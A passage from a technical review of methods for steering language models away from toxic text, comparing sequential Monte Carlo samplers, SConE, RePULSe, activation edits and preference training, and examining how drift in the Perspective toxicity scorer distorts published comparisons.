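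They also raise very low weights to a minimum of $1/N$ of the largest, where $N$ is the number of particles, so that particles that start poorly have time to recover. This deliberately distorts the target distribution. In detoxification, the particles with very low weights are often the toxic ones, so the minimum would protect some text that the sampler is supposed to remove.

The tests gave maths and coding problems to diffusion language models, which start with fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. On one set of school maths problems, the number of original particles with surviving descendants rose from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16. The share of problems for which at least one particle was correct rose in all 12 settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points, and final accuracy rose in 11. Variety probably matters less in detoxification, where many different replies are acceptable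 and the user needs only one.

Other remedies include gradual sharpening and rewriting after resampling. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) samples from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution and increases the sharpening gradually over the first tokens, so that early differences between particles don't decide the outcome. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) proposes a change to a particle after resampling and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which preserves the target distribution while letting identical copies become different.

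*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) gives each particle several possible next steps. The program picks one in proportion to its weight and gives the particle the average weight of them all, so the particle's weight depends less on a single lucky or unlucky draw. In a variant called fully adapted nested SMC, the program evaluates the possible next steps before it resamples, so copies of a promising particle can continue differently straight away.

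Another test also steered towards toxic text, this time with a diffusion model. It didn't require training a twist function, because a diffusion model can predict the whole finished text at every step and the classifier can score that prediction. The figures below come from 150 continuations of 100 tokens each.

| Method | Toxic share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.003 | 85.3 |
| Best-of-n | 0.022 | 55.5 |
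| Ordinary SMC | 0.25 | 49.0 |
| Nested SMC | 0.39 | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 0.40 | 42.9 |

Ordinary SMC found far more of the rare texts than best-of-n did, and nested SMC found more still. But nested SMC evaluates 32 candidates per step when it uses four particles with eight candidates each. Its advantage also depended on text length. In a test with eight particles where the classifier scored 300 tokens, the toxic share was 0.29 for ordinary SMC, 0.30 for nested SMC and 0.47 for the fully adapted method.

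Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also corrected an earlier algorithm that used the new estimate as the weight without dividing it by the old one. Without that division, the intermediate estimates don't cancel, so the earlier algorithm samples from the wrong distribution however many particles it uses.

### When the twist function is poor

A twist function is hardest to learn when the target is rare, which is also when it would help the sampler most. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) studied this with the same story model in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of drafts when the target used the classifier's toxicity probability, and 0.06% when it used the tenth power of that probability. At the lower rate, a small twist network got too few useful examples.

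To fix this, they train the base model on the sampler's output, learn a new twist function for the changed model, and repeat. They adjust the scores to keep the original target. The KL divergence from the target to the proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round, but only to 7.02 after a second. The samples' toxicity moved closer to the target's over the rounds. Training the base model gives up one attraction of steering, which is that the model stays unchanged.

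Starting with a bad twist function can also harm later training. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compared two ways to find toxic examples for training a diffusion model. Scores on a held-out measure ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 when the learned twist function guided the search throughout, and from 0.81 to 0.93 when direct estimates from sampled endings guided it instead. Starting with direct estimates and switching to the twist function for the last quarter of training did almost as well as using direct estimates throughout.

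Another response is to let the sampler remove tokens it has already chosen. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to address the compounding errors that also affect FUDGE. If A and B should be equally likely at every position, but the estimate is 10% too high after each A, the sampler picks A 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to notice over 20 tokens, but over 400 it produces about 210 As instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation.

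The VGB algorithm moves at random through the tree of possible texts. Each step either adds a token or deletes the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimates. If it runs long enough, finished texts appear in the target proportions even if the estimates for unfinished texts are wrong.

Backtracking helps most when an error is detected one step late. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the estimate reflects every token except the newest. This estimate can't help choose the next token, but it can show that the previous one was a mistake. A toxicity classifier that recognises an insult only after it appears has a similar weakness. Their experiments covered bracket matching, test cases for Python code and artificial tasks, so the benefit for toxicity remains a conjecture.

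### SConE and the classifier's gradient

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, object that SMC can need a huge number of particles, loses variety when it resamples, and depends on a well-designed proposal. Their Semantic Control Estimator, or SConE, uses the next-token rule directly. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Take the base model's ten most likely candidates.
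2. Draft a continuation for each. The draft starts as a rough sample from the base model, and ModernBERT, a masked language model that predicts missing words from both sides, revises it in blocks.
3. At each position in the draft, use the masked model to find which other tokens would fit. Treating positions as independent gives a local distribution over similar texts, as in Gen-C.
4. Run the toxicity classifier on the draft, and compute the gradient of its score with respect to the token embeddings.
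5. Estimate the average score over the similar texts, multiply the candidate's base probability by it, and rescale.

The base model normally needs one pass per token to continue a text. The masked model is faster because it can revise many positions at once, and several processes can edit the same draft without waiting for each other. The resulting drafts are rougher, but they only need to give a general idea of how a sentence might continue.

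Step 5 uses a first-order approximation, which treats the classifier as a straight line near the draft. Let $d$ be the draft including its prefix, $e(d)$ the average embedding of its tokens, and $\bar e$ the expected average embedding over the local distribution. Then

$$a(x_{\le t}) \approx s(d) + \nabla s(d) \cdot \big(\bar e - e(d)\big)$$

The first term is the classifier's score for the draft. The second estimates how much that score would change, on average, if similar texts replaced the draft. One run of the classifier therefore approximates the average score across the local distribution.

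After the prefix "The referee was a", the next word is "pro" with probability 0.4 or the insult with probability 0.6, and the true lookahead probability is 0.41. If "pro" has an embedding of 0 and the insult has an embedding of 1, the expected embedding is 0.6. If the classifier's score follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve from 0.95 at 0 to 0.05 at 1, the slope at both ends is −0.28.

If the draft contains "pro", the estimate is $0.95 - 0.28 \times 0.6 = 0.78$. If it contains the insult, the estimate is $0.05 + 0.28 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. Each estimate is closer to 0.41 than the draft's own score. In this symmetrical example, the estimates also average exactly 0.41 over many drafts. But an estimate from a single draft still has a large error, and SConE uses very few drafts for its decision at each token.

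The paper's pseudocode exponentiates the classifier's estimates before multiplying. This matches the next-token rule if the classifier outputs log-probabilities. If it outputs ordinary probabilities between 0 and 1, this step can raise one candidate's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most about 2.7.

### Where a straight line should fail

A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes to the draft, but a single word can change toxicity a lot. When the classifier is almost certain about the draft, its curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate is close to the draft's own score. The estimated toxicity can then be low for a harmless draft even when most other endings are insults.

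Where the curve is steep, the line can give an estimate outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. In the example, the score halfway between "pro" and the insult is 0.5 and the slope is −1.47. If the expected embedding were 0.4 further towards the insult, the estimate would be −0.09.

Averaging embeddings also discards word order in the correction term. "You are not stupid, he is" and "He is not stupid, you are" have the same average embedding because they contain the same words (ignoring capitalization). The classifier processes the draft's words in order, but the formula can't distinguish an insulting reordering from a harmless one. It also misses combinations, such as two words that are offensive only together, because a first-order formula adds up the effect of each change separately.

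SConE also considers only ten candidates, so, like DExperts, it can't restore a better token from outside that set.

### What the SConE experiment found

Ahmed and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B on 400 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. For each prompt, they generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens each. For best-of-n, they kept the least toxic of ten drafts for each continuation. They measured perplexity with Llama 3 70B.

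| Method | Toxicity probability | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.25% | 10.0% | 64.5% | 0.371 | 12.18 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 3.0% | 31.5% | 0.182 | 8.00 |
| Best-of-n | 2.75% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.049 | 15.46 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.019 | 14.88 |

Of 400 toxic prompts, 149 led to at least one toxic continuation without steering, compared with 11 with best-of-n and 1 with SConE. If best-of-n and SConE were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. The size of the difference is uncertain, because one failure in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. On non-toxic prompts, the counts were two and one, which are too small to tell the two methods apart.

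The remaining best-of-n failures probably come from a few very difficult prompts. If half of a prompt's drafts are toxic, all ten will be toxic about 0.1% of the time, but if 90% are toxic, this rises to 35%. Lookahead is most useful on such prompts because it can steer the text towards endings that ten independent drafts would miss.

The reverse experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers steered towards toxicity, SConE succeeded at least once for 88% of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 37% for best-of-n. Toxic endings are rare for these prompts, so best-of-n often finds none among its ten drafts. But perplexity rose to 23.87 with SConE and only 13.97 with best-of-n, which suggests that forcing unlikely text made the output less fluent.

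Several features of the test make SConE's advantage over other methods hard to judge. The methods didn't get equal amounts of computation, and best-of-n would have fewer failures with more drafts. Best-of-n also excluded unlikely tokens, while the unsteered runs used a different sampling setting, so selection may not explain the whole drop from 149 to 11. Beam search had low toxicity and perplexity partly because its text was repetitive. The same classifier steered the text and measured its toxicity, which favours both best-of-n and SConE. The paper doesn't compare SConE with SMC, although it criticises SMC at length.

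### Access and computing needs

When the base model is the proposal, SMC doesn't need token probabilities, because the weights depend only on the twist function or classifier. But it must be able to continue any prefix from where it stopped. Lew and colleagues note that doing this one token at a time through OpenAI's interface would take too many calls to be practical, because the service doesn't store earlier computation and each request must resend the growing text.

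A twist-based proposal needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), it also takes two passes per generated token, one through the base model and one through the twist network. A larger twist network could give better estimates, but each pass through it would take longer.

SConE needs only the ten highest token probabilities at each step, so an interface that returns the top 20 would be enough if it could also continue prefixes. The classifier has to provide gradients, which rules out scoring services such as Perspective. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* avoids this requirement by estimating a gradient from repeated runs of the model and the scorer.

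The table shows the main computation for one 25-token reply. It assumes ten drafts or particles for each method except SConE, which has ten candidates per token and one draft per candidate.

| Method | Access to the base model | Base-model steps | Classifier or twist evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished text | 250 | 10 |
| SMC, classifier checks every token | Can continue any prefix | 250 | 250 |
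| SMC with a twist-based proposal | All token probabilities | 250 | 250 by the twist network, 10 by the classifier |
| SConE | Top ten probabilities, can continue any prefix | 25, plus rough drafts | 250, with gradients |

Generating drafts could be the most compute-intensive part of SConE. In the published settings, each prefix gets two chains of 20 revisions, and each chain starts with 25 tokens from the base model. If the program runs new chains for every candidate at every step, one reply takes 10,000 revisions by the masked model and up to 12,500 extra base-model steps. Best-of-n or rejection sampling could generate 500 complete drafts with the same number of base-model steps.

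## Is it better to steer each reply or to retrain the model?

Steering takes extra computation for every reply, and a method such as SConE can use far more than it takes to write the reply itself. Retraining changes the model's weights once so that it writes less toxic text without steering. In theory, both can aim at the same target distribution. Retraining suits a developer who has access to the weights, a single standard of toxicity and a lot of traffic, while steering suits people who can't change the model or who need many standards. The two can also be combined, and the few direct tests suggest that steering still reduces toxicity in models already trained to behave well.

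### Why both approaches share a target

Developers often retrain models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes replies, a reward function $r(x)$ scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. With no other constraint, the model that maximizes reward would write only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

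To prevent collapse, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model $p$. The retrained model $\pi$ then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by treating the probability of each text as a variable and requiring the probabilities to sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another gains nothing, which gives

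$$\log \pi(x) = \log p(x) + \beta r(x) + \text{constant}$$

Taking exponentials gives the best possible model:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}$$

If $\beta r(x)$ is the logarithm of the non-toxic score $s(x)$, then $e^{\beta r(x)} = s(x)$, and $\pi^*$ is exactly the target distribution that steering tries to sample from. The referee example shows this with $\beta = 1$ and $r(x) = \ln s(x)$:

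| Model | Average reward | KL from base | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.919 | 0 | −0.919 |
| Always "fair today" | −0.020 | 0.693 | −0.713 |
| Target distribution | −0.093 | 0.271 | −0.364 |

Always writing "fair today" gets the most reward, but the penalty outweighs the gain.

The match depends on the choice of reward. If a developer kept $\beta = 1$ but used the score itself as the reward instead of its logarithm, the best possible model would write the insult 14.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% in the target. In practice, reward models have arbitrary scales, so RL often has a somewhat different target from a steering method that uses the same classifier.

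Korbak and colleagues describe steering as inference by sampling and fine-tuning as variational inference, which searches for the weights whose distribution is closest to the target. Either approach can fail because the target is wrong or because the method doesn't reach it. If a classifier mistook a dialect for abuse, for example, the target would be wrong for both. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence in the other direction, to simulate the effect of RL on black-box agents.

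### How training can miss the target

The RL objective can also be written as

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big)$$

so training minimises the divergence from the retrained model to the target. This divergence is an average over texts that the retrained model writes, and it penalises omitted texts only mildly. A model that always wrote "fair today" would have a divergence of just 0.35, although it never writes "a pro". Measured in the other direction, from the target to the model, the divergence would be infinite.

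*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested what happens when the model can't represent the target exactly, using very simple models in which each token depends only on the one before. With a weak penalty, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but with almost no variety. Their total variation distance from the target, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, averaged 0.70. The best model of the same type could reach 0.36. The pattern held for all eight random base models.

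The model that minimised the divergence in the other direction produced more varied outputs, but only 43% of them were valid. A transformer can represent far more distributions than these models, so the conflict between variety and validity should be milder, though training still isn't guaranteed to reach the target. Rejection sampling is guaranteed to reach it if the user can generate enough drafts.

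### Cost, new attributes and access

A retrained model takes no extra time per reply. TRACE adds 10–20%, and best-of-10 needs ten drafts. Weng and colleagues list 16 hours of training for DAPT, which continues a model's training on non-toxic text. At TRACE's overhead, 16 hours of extra computation builds up after 80 to 160 hours of generating text. TRACE also needs about 20 hours to set up its hidden Markov model, so for one attribute and heavy use, retraining takes less computation. (These times come from different graphics cards, so the comparison is rough.)

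Steering saves more time over retraining when there are many attributes to control. Ten separate rounds of DAPT would take 160 hours, while ten TRACE classifiers would take under two minutes once the hidden Markov model exists. Steering also makes it practical to give each user a different standard, whereas retraining would require a separate set of weights for each user.

Retraining requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning, while some forms of steering need only the model's finished text. However, anyone who downloads a model can run it without the steering, whereas the effects of retraining stay in the weights unless someone trains the model further.

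### TRACE against preference training

Weng and colleagues compared TRACE with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RL. DPO trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. It is derived from the same KL-penalised objective.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
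|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| With DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| With TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| With DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 0.74 |
| With TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.68 | 0.86 |

On GPT-2 Large, DPO and TRACE removed about the same amount of toxicity, though TRACE did better with its optional sharpening. On Gemma 2B, about 60 of 1,000 prompts still led to a toxic continuation with DPO, compared with about 20 with TRACE.

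TRACE and DPO differ more clearly in the variety of text they leave. TRACE left the entropy of GPT-2 Large's continuations almost unchanged at 52.5, while DPO lowered it to 39.5. Even if these figures are in bits, the smaller of the two usual units, DPO's drop is equivalent to having thousands of times fewer equally likely continuations. Removing toxic text shouldn't require such a large drop, because most of GPT-2's individual outputs are already harmless, so conditioning on harmlessness should barely change the entropy.

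Weng and colleagues interpret DPO's low perplexity as a sign of repetitive or unnatural text, but their own test with GPT-4o mini as a judge only partly supports this. The judge rated DPO's fluency on Gemma at 3.94 out of 5, higher than the base model's or TRACE's. It gave similar ratings for diversity, 2.86 for DPO and 2.94 for TRACE.

Weng and colleagues also ran the DPO baseline themselves, using code adapted from other settings. They report one result per model and don't show how toxicity and variety change with the strength of DPO's penalty. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety. They had also fitted TRACE's word weights to scores from Perspective, which they then used to score both methods. The comparison shows that steering can match a reasonable attempt at preference training, but a team that specialised in DPO might have got better results from it.

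### Training against rare failures

Ordinary RL directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes one during training, so it has fewer chances to do this as training succeeds and bad replies become rarer. If training uses 20,000 prompts with five replies each, a failure that occurs once in a million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a full pass over the prompts. A service that answers billions of queries would still produce that failure thousands of times.

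*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, which uses steering in reverse to find such failures during training. A second language model, the proposal, learns to write the bad replies that the main model is still most likely to produce. Its target is

$$\sigma(x) \propto \pi(x)\,e^{-\beta r(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the main model at its current stage of training, and the minus sign gives more weight to text with low rewards. Suppose training has already reduced the probability of the referee insult to 1%, with "fair today" at 71% and "a pro" at 28%. With $r = \ln s$ and $\beta = 2$, the insult makes up 79% of the proposal's target, so it comes up often in training.

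Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal writes several replies to a prompt, and the program weights them to match $\sigma$ more closely.
2. A form of twist learning updates the proposal.
3. The main model writes its own replies, and ordinary RL computes an update from their rewards.
4. The program adds a second term to this update, which lowers the probability of the weighted bad replies.

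The main model's weights $\theta$ therefore move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. The researchers first tried scoring the bad replies against each other. This raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model soon learned to write bad replies.

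The toy test calculates the exact probability of a bad continuation, meaning one that contains any token from a short list, mostly swear words. DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The program added the probability of a bad first token to the probability of a harmless first token followed by a bad second one. This took one pass through the model for the first token and about 50,000 for the second.

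Standard RL lowered the total quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended with a far lower total than standard RL, with nearly the same average reward. The paper shows the size of the gap only in graphs. This test had no KL penalty, and by the end the main model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", an example of distribution collapse. In a second version with a strong KL penalty, the continuations included "good man" and "college professor". RePULSe still gave a better trade-off there than RL with extra penalties for low rewards.

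The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke harmful answers. A reply counted as bad if a reward model gave it a score below a very low threshold, so bad replies included harmful advice as well as toxic language.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM 135M Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
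| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad reply | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test replies per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs replies from two models, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, which meant RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad replies, although with SmolLM this held only at lower probabilities. A version that searched for bad replies with the main model instead of a learned proposal did worse, which suggests that the learned proposal helps.

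RePULSe's advantage depends on the main model being almost fully trained. With weaker KL penalties, training took longer to settle, and standard RL with twice the updates did much better than RePULSe. The researchers expect RePULSe to win eventually there too, but they didn't have the computing power to check. They also warn that a model with very few bad outputs may give the proposal model too little to learn from, which would limit the method on the models most people use. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it is trained to write harmful replies.

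RePULSe aims to produce less bad text than the target that RL and steering share. That target still contains some bad text if the base model does, so any model with less of it must score lower on the KL-penalised objective. A developer may well accept the lower score to reduce severe but rare failures.

### Editing activations and embeddings

Some methods steer a model by changing its internal numbers instead of its token probabilities. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. It estimates which heads are most responsible for toxicity, then shifts their outputs in the direction that separates non-toxic sentences from toxic paraphrases. This lowered Llama 3 8B's average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183 on prompts based on a dataset of machine-written hate speech, and left perplexity at 13.0. On another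 dataset, a much stronger edit reduced toxicity to 0.011 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 29.9.

TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, changes the prompt's embeddings instead. Without it, GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 63.9% of 1,199 difficult prompts. TIDE reduced this to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. The rate is so low partly because TIDE keeps adjusting the embeddings until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5, and the test used the same scorer and cutoff. TIDE took up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for reward-augmented decoding.

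Neither method samples from the target distribution. The size of an edit has no fixed relation to the probability that a text is toxic, so a developer has to find a suitable size by trial and error.

### Steering a model that already has safety training

Safety training can complement steering by reducing the number of drafts that steering has to reject. If the percentages that Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu reported for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction training, were the chance that any single draft is toxic, training would cut the drafts that rejection sampling with a perfect classifier needs, on average, from 1.25 to 1.03 on harmless prompts and from 83 to 2.7 on toxic ones. The trained model would still need steering, mainly on toxic prompts.

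The direct evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion. SASA, which uses the base model as its own guide, greatly reduced the toxicity of an instruction-trained Llama on difficult prompts. Wang and colleagues also used instruction-trained models throughout, and in one experiment they retrained selected heads of Llama 3 8B before steering it.

| Llama 3 8B, 36 heads | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
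|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Retrained | 0.231 | 13.6 |
| Steered | 0.183 | 13.0 |
| Retrained and steered | 0.169 | 13.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that retraining accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. That fits their results with 18 heads, where retraining accounted for about 60% of the combined reduction. With 36 heads, however, steering accounted for about three quarters. The result also may not carry over to ordinary safety training, because their retraining aimed to concentrate information about toxicity in the chosen heads.

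Human raters saw a smaller change than these scores might suggest. Two raters labeled texts as toxic (1) or not (0) without knowing which method had produced them. Llama's average toxicity was 0.240 without steering and 0.184 with it. With 60 texts per method, that would be a difference of about three texts.

Weng and colleagues didn't apply TRACE to their DPO-trained models, although this would have been a simple way to test whether lookahead still helps after preference training.

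## How far can the reported results be trusted?

The published results are good evidence that steering can greatly reduce measured toxicity, but they don't reliably rank the best methods. Many tables combine toxicity scores from different years, even though the scoring service changed in between. Often the same classifier both steered the text and scored it, and human raters tend to see a smaller improvement than classifiers do.

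### Old scores beside a new baseline

Taken literally, TRACE's main table shows that two methods meant to reduce toxicity made the model more toxic. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a toxicity probability of 0.254, compared with 0.518 for PPLM and 0.360 for DAPT, a retraining method.

According to the TRACE paper's appendix, Weng and colleagues took the scores for DExperts, GeDi, PPLM and DAPT from the 2021 DExperts paper and four other scores from two papers published in 2022. In the 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, about twice the figure in TRACE's table. Both papers used the same 10,000 prompts and sampling setting, with 25 continuations per prompt.

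It is fairer to compare each method with the baseline from its own source, as the table below does. The table also includes two other methods that retrain the model, PPO and Quark. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorts the model's outputs into five groups by toxicity score, trains the model to write each group after a matching label, and then prompts it with the label for the least toxic group.

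| Method | Toxicity probability | Change from TRACE's baseline | Change from its own baseline | Change in expected maximum toxicity from its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.518 | +104% | −0.4% | −1% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | +42% | −31% | −19% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | −15% | −58% | −31% |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | −50% | −75% | −40% |
| PPO | 0.044 | −83% | −92% | −59% |
| Quark | 0.035 | −86% | −93% | −63% |
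| TRACE | 0.026 | −90% | −90% | −51% |
| TRACE, sharpened | 0.016 | −94% | −94% | −58% |

PPLM now has almost no effect instead of a harmful one, and DAPT helps. The first four methods rank the same on either baseline because all four scores come from one paper. TRACE still beats DExperts, though by less, but it no longer beats reinforcement learning, since PPO and Quark achieve about the same reduction.

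Even these figures are uncertain, because Lu and colleagues scored PPO and Quark with the Perspective API between January and May 2022 but copied their GPT-2 baseline from the 2021 paper. If the API was giving lower toxicity scores by then, part of the apparent reduction came from the change in scoring.

### How Perspective changed

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) show how large such changes can be in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (given as 49% in the paper's text). Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale, only 5,228 still scored that high.

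Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club whose name includes the word "Semen" fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some prompts with unusual compound swear words rose sharply. The newer version may well be more accurate, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

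The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had been running for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from its 37 models. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. For UDDIA, a steering method from late 2022, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months. The researchers found no announcement that explained the drop, and Perspective's operators had said they couldn't notify users of every update.

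Old prompt labels cause a further error. Most papers still use the 2020 scores to separate toxic prompts from non-toxic ones, so their "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well as rescoring the outputs, measured toxicity on toxic prompts rose.

### Why percentages don't solve the problem

Comparing each method with its own baseline isn't enough, because an update to the toxicity scorer doesn't change all scores in proportion. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) report figures in *Goodtriever* that show this. They rescored the earlier outputs of DAPT, GeDi and PPLM and ran DExperts again. Their baseline for GPT-2 Large was 0.39 for expected maximum toxicity and 0.25 for toxicity probability, almost the same as TRACE's.

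| Method | Toxicity probability, 2021 | Toxicity probability, 2023 | Reduction, 2021 | Reduction, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.25 | | |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.24 | 0.4% | 4% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.09 | 31% | 64% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.06 | 58% | 76% |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 0.02 | 75% | 92% |

DAPT's reduction doubled although its text was the same. This can happen because toxicity probability only counts texts that score above 0.5. Suppose the worst continuation of a prompt scores 0.90 without steering and 0.55 with it. If an update lowers both scores by 0.1, only the unsteered text still counts as toxic.

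The 2023 figures also change the comparison between TRACE and DExperts. In TRACE's table, DExperts has about five times TRACE's toxicity probability. With the newer scores, DExperts has 0.02 and TRACE has 0.026, which is a tie given the rounding. TRACE is slightly ahead on expected maximum toxicity (0.187, compared with 0.21), and perplexity is about equal. The matching baselines suggest but don't prove that Perspective scored text similarly in both studies. If it did, TRACE's main advantages over DExperts are speed and the ease of adding attributes, and its advantage in removing toxicity is small.

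Goodtriever, which replaces DExperts' two guide models with searchable stores of toxic and non-toxic comments, reached 0.22 and 0.04 on the same two measures. Three different methods therefore perform about equally well once the same, or nearly the same, version of the judge scores them all.

Rescoring is the best way to correct for drift, but it will be impossible with Perspective once the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and isn't offering direct help with migration. After the closure, nobody will be able to compare a new method with an old table of results on the same Perspective scale, unless someone has already scored and published the texts. A downloadable classifier avoids this problem because its weights don't change unless the user replaces them.

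### When the steering classifier also judges the result

Drift affects comparisons between papers. Using the same classifier to steer the model and evaluate its output can also distort results within one paper. Steering removes text that the classifier labels toxic but leaves toxic text that it mislabels as non-toxic, and the evaluation then misses the same text.

The earlier filter example shows the size of the effect. In that example, 5% of drafts were toxic, and the classifier flagged 90% of toxic drafts and 5% of clean ones. We can add a second classifier that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first.

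| Judge | Toxic share before filtering | Toxic share after filtering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used as the filter | 9.25% | 0% | 100% |
| A second, independent classifier | 9.25% | 5.47% | 41% |
| A reader who makes no mistakes | 5% | 0.55% | 89% |

The shared judge reports a perfect result. The independent judge is too pessimistic, because most of what it flags after filtering is harmless text. Knowing its error rates makes it possible to correct for this, by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates:

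$$\frac{0.0547 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.0055$$

This recovers the true share of 0.55%. The correction needs error rates measured on steered text, because a steering method may produce more of the sentences that both classifiers misclassify.

SConE is the clearest case of a method evaluated with the same classifier that steers it. One RoBERTa classifier both guided the text and produced the reported toxicity scores. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its score can serve as the "ground truth" because it defines the attribute they want to control. That is reasonable for testing whether SConE reaches its target distribution. But the toxicity probability of 0.25% then shows only that this classifier detected almost no toxicity, and a reader might find more.

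This problem is milder for TRACE. Its word weights were fitted to Perspective scores, so it may benefit from Perspective's reliance on swear words, but the weights are too simple to exploit subtler quirks. GPT-4o mini, which wasn't used for steering, also rated TRACE's text as less toxic, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of Perspective.

Quark used Perspective both as its training reward and to measure toxicity, which may have made its reported results look better. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) re-implemented PPO and Quark with a reward from a classifier trained on public comments, but still measured toxicity with Perspective. Toxicity probability was 0.130 for PPO and 0.118 for Quark, about three times the 0.044 and 0.035 in Lu and colleagues' paper. Later versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so these changes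 probably don't explain the increase, but different training settings might.

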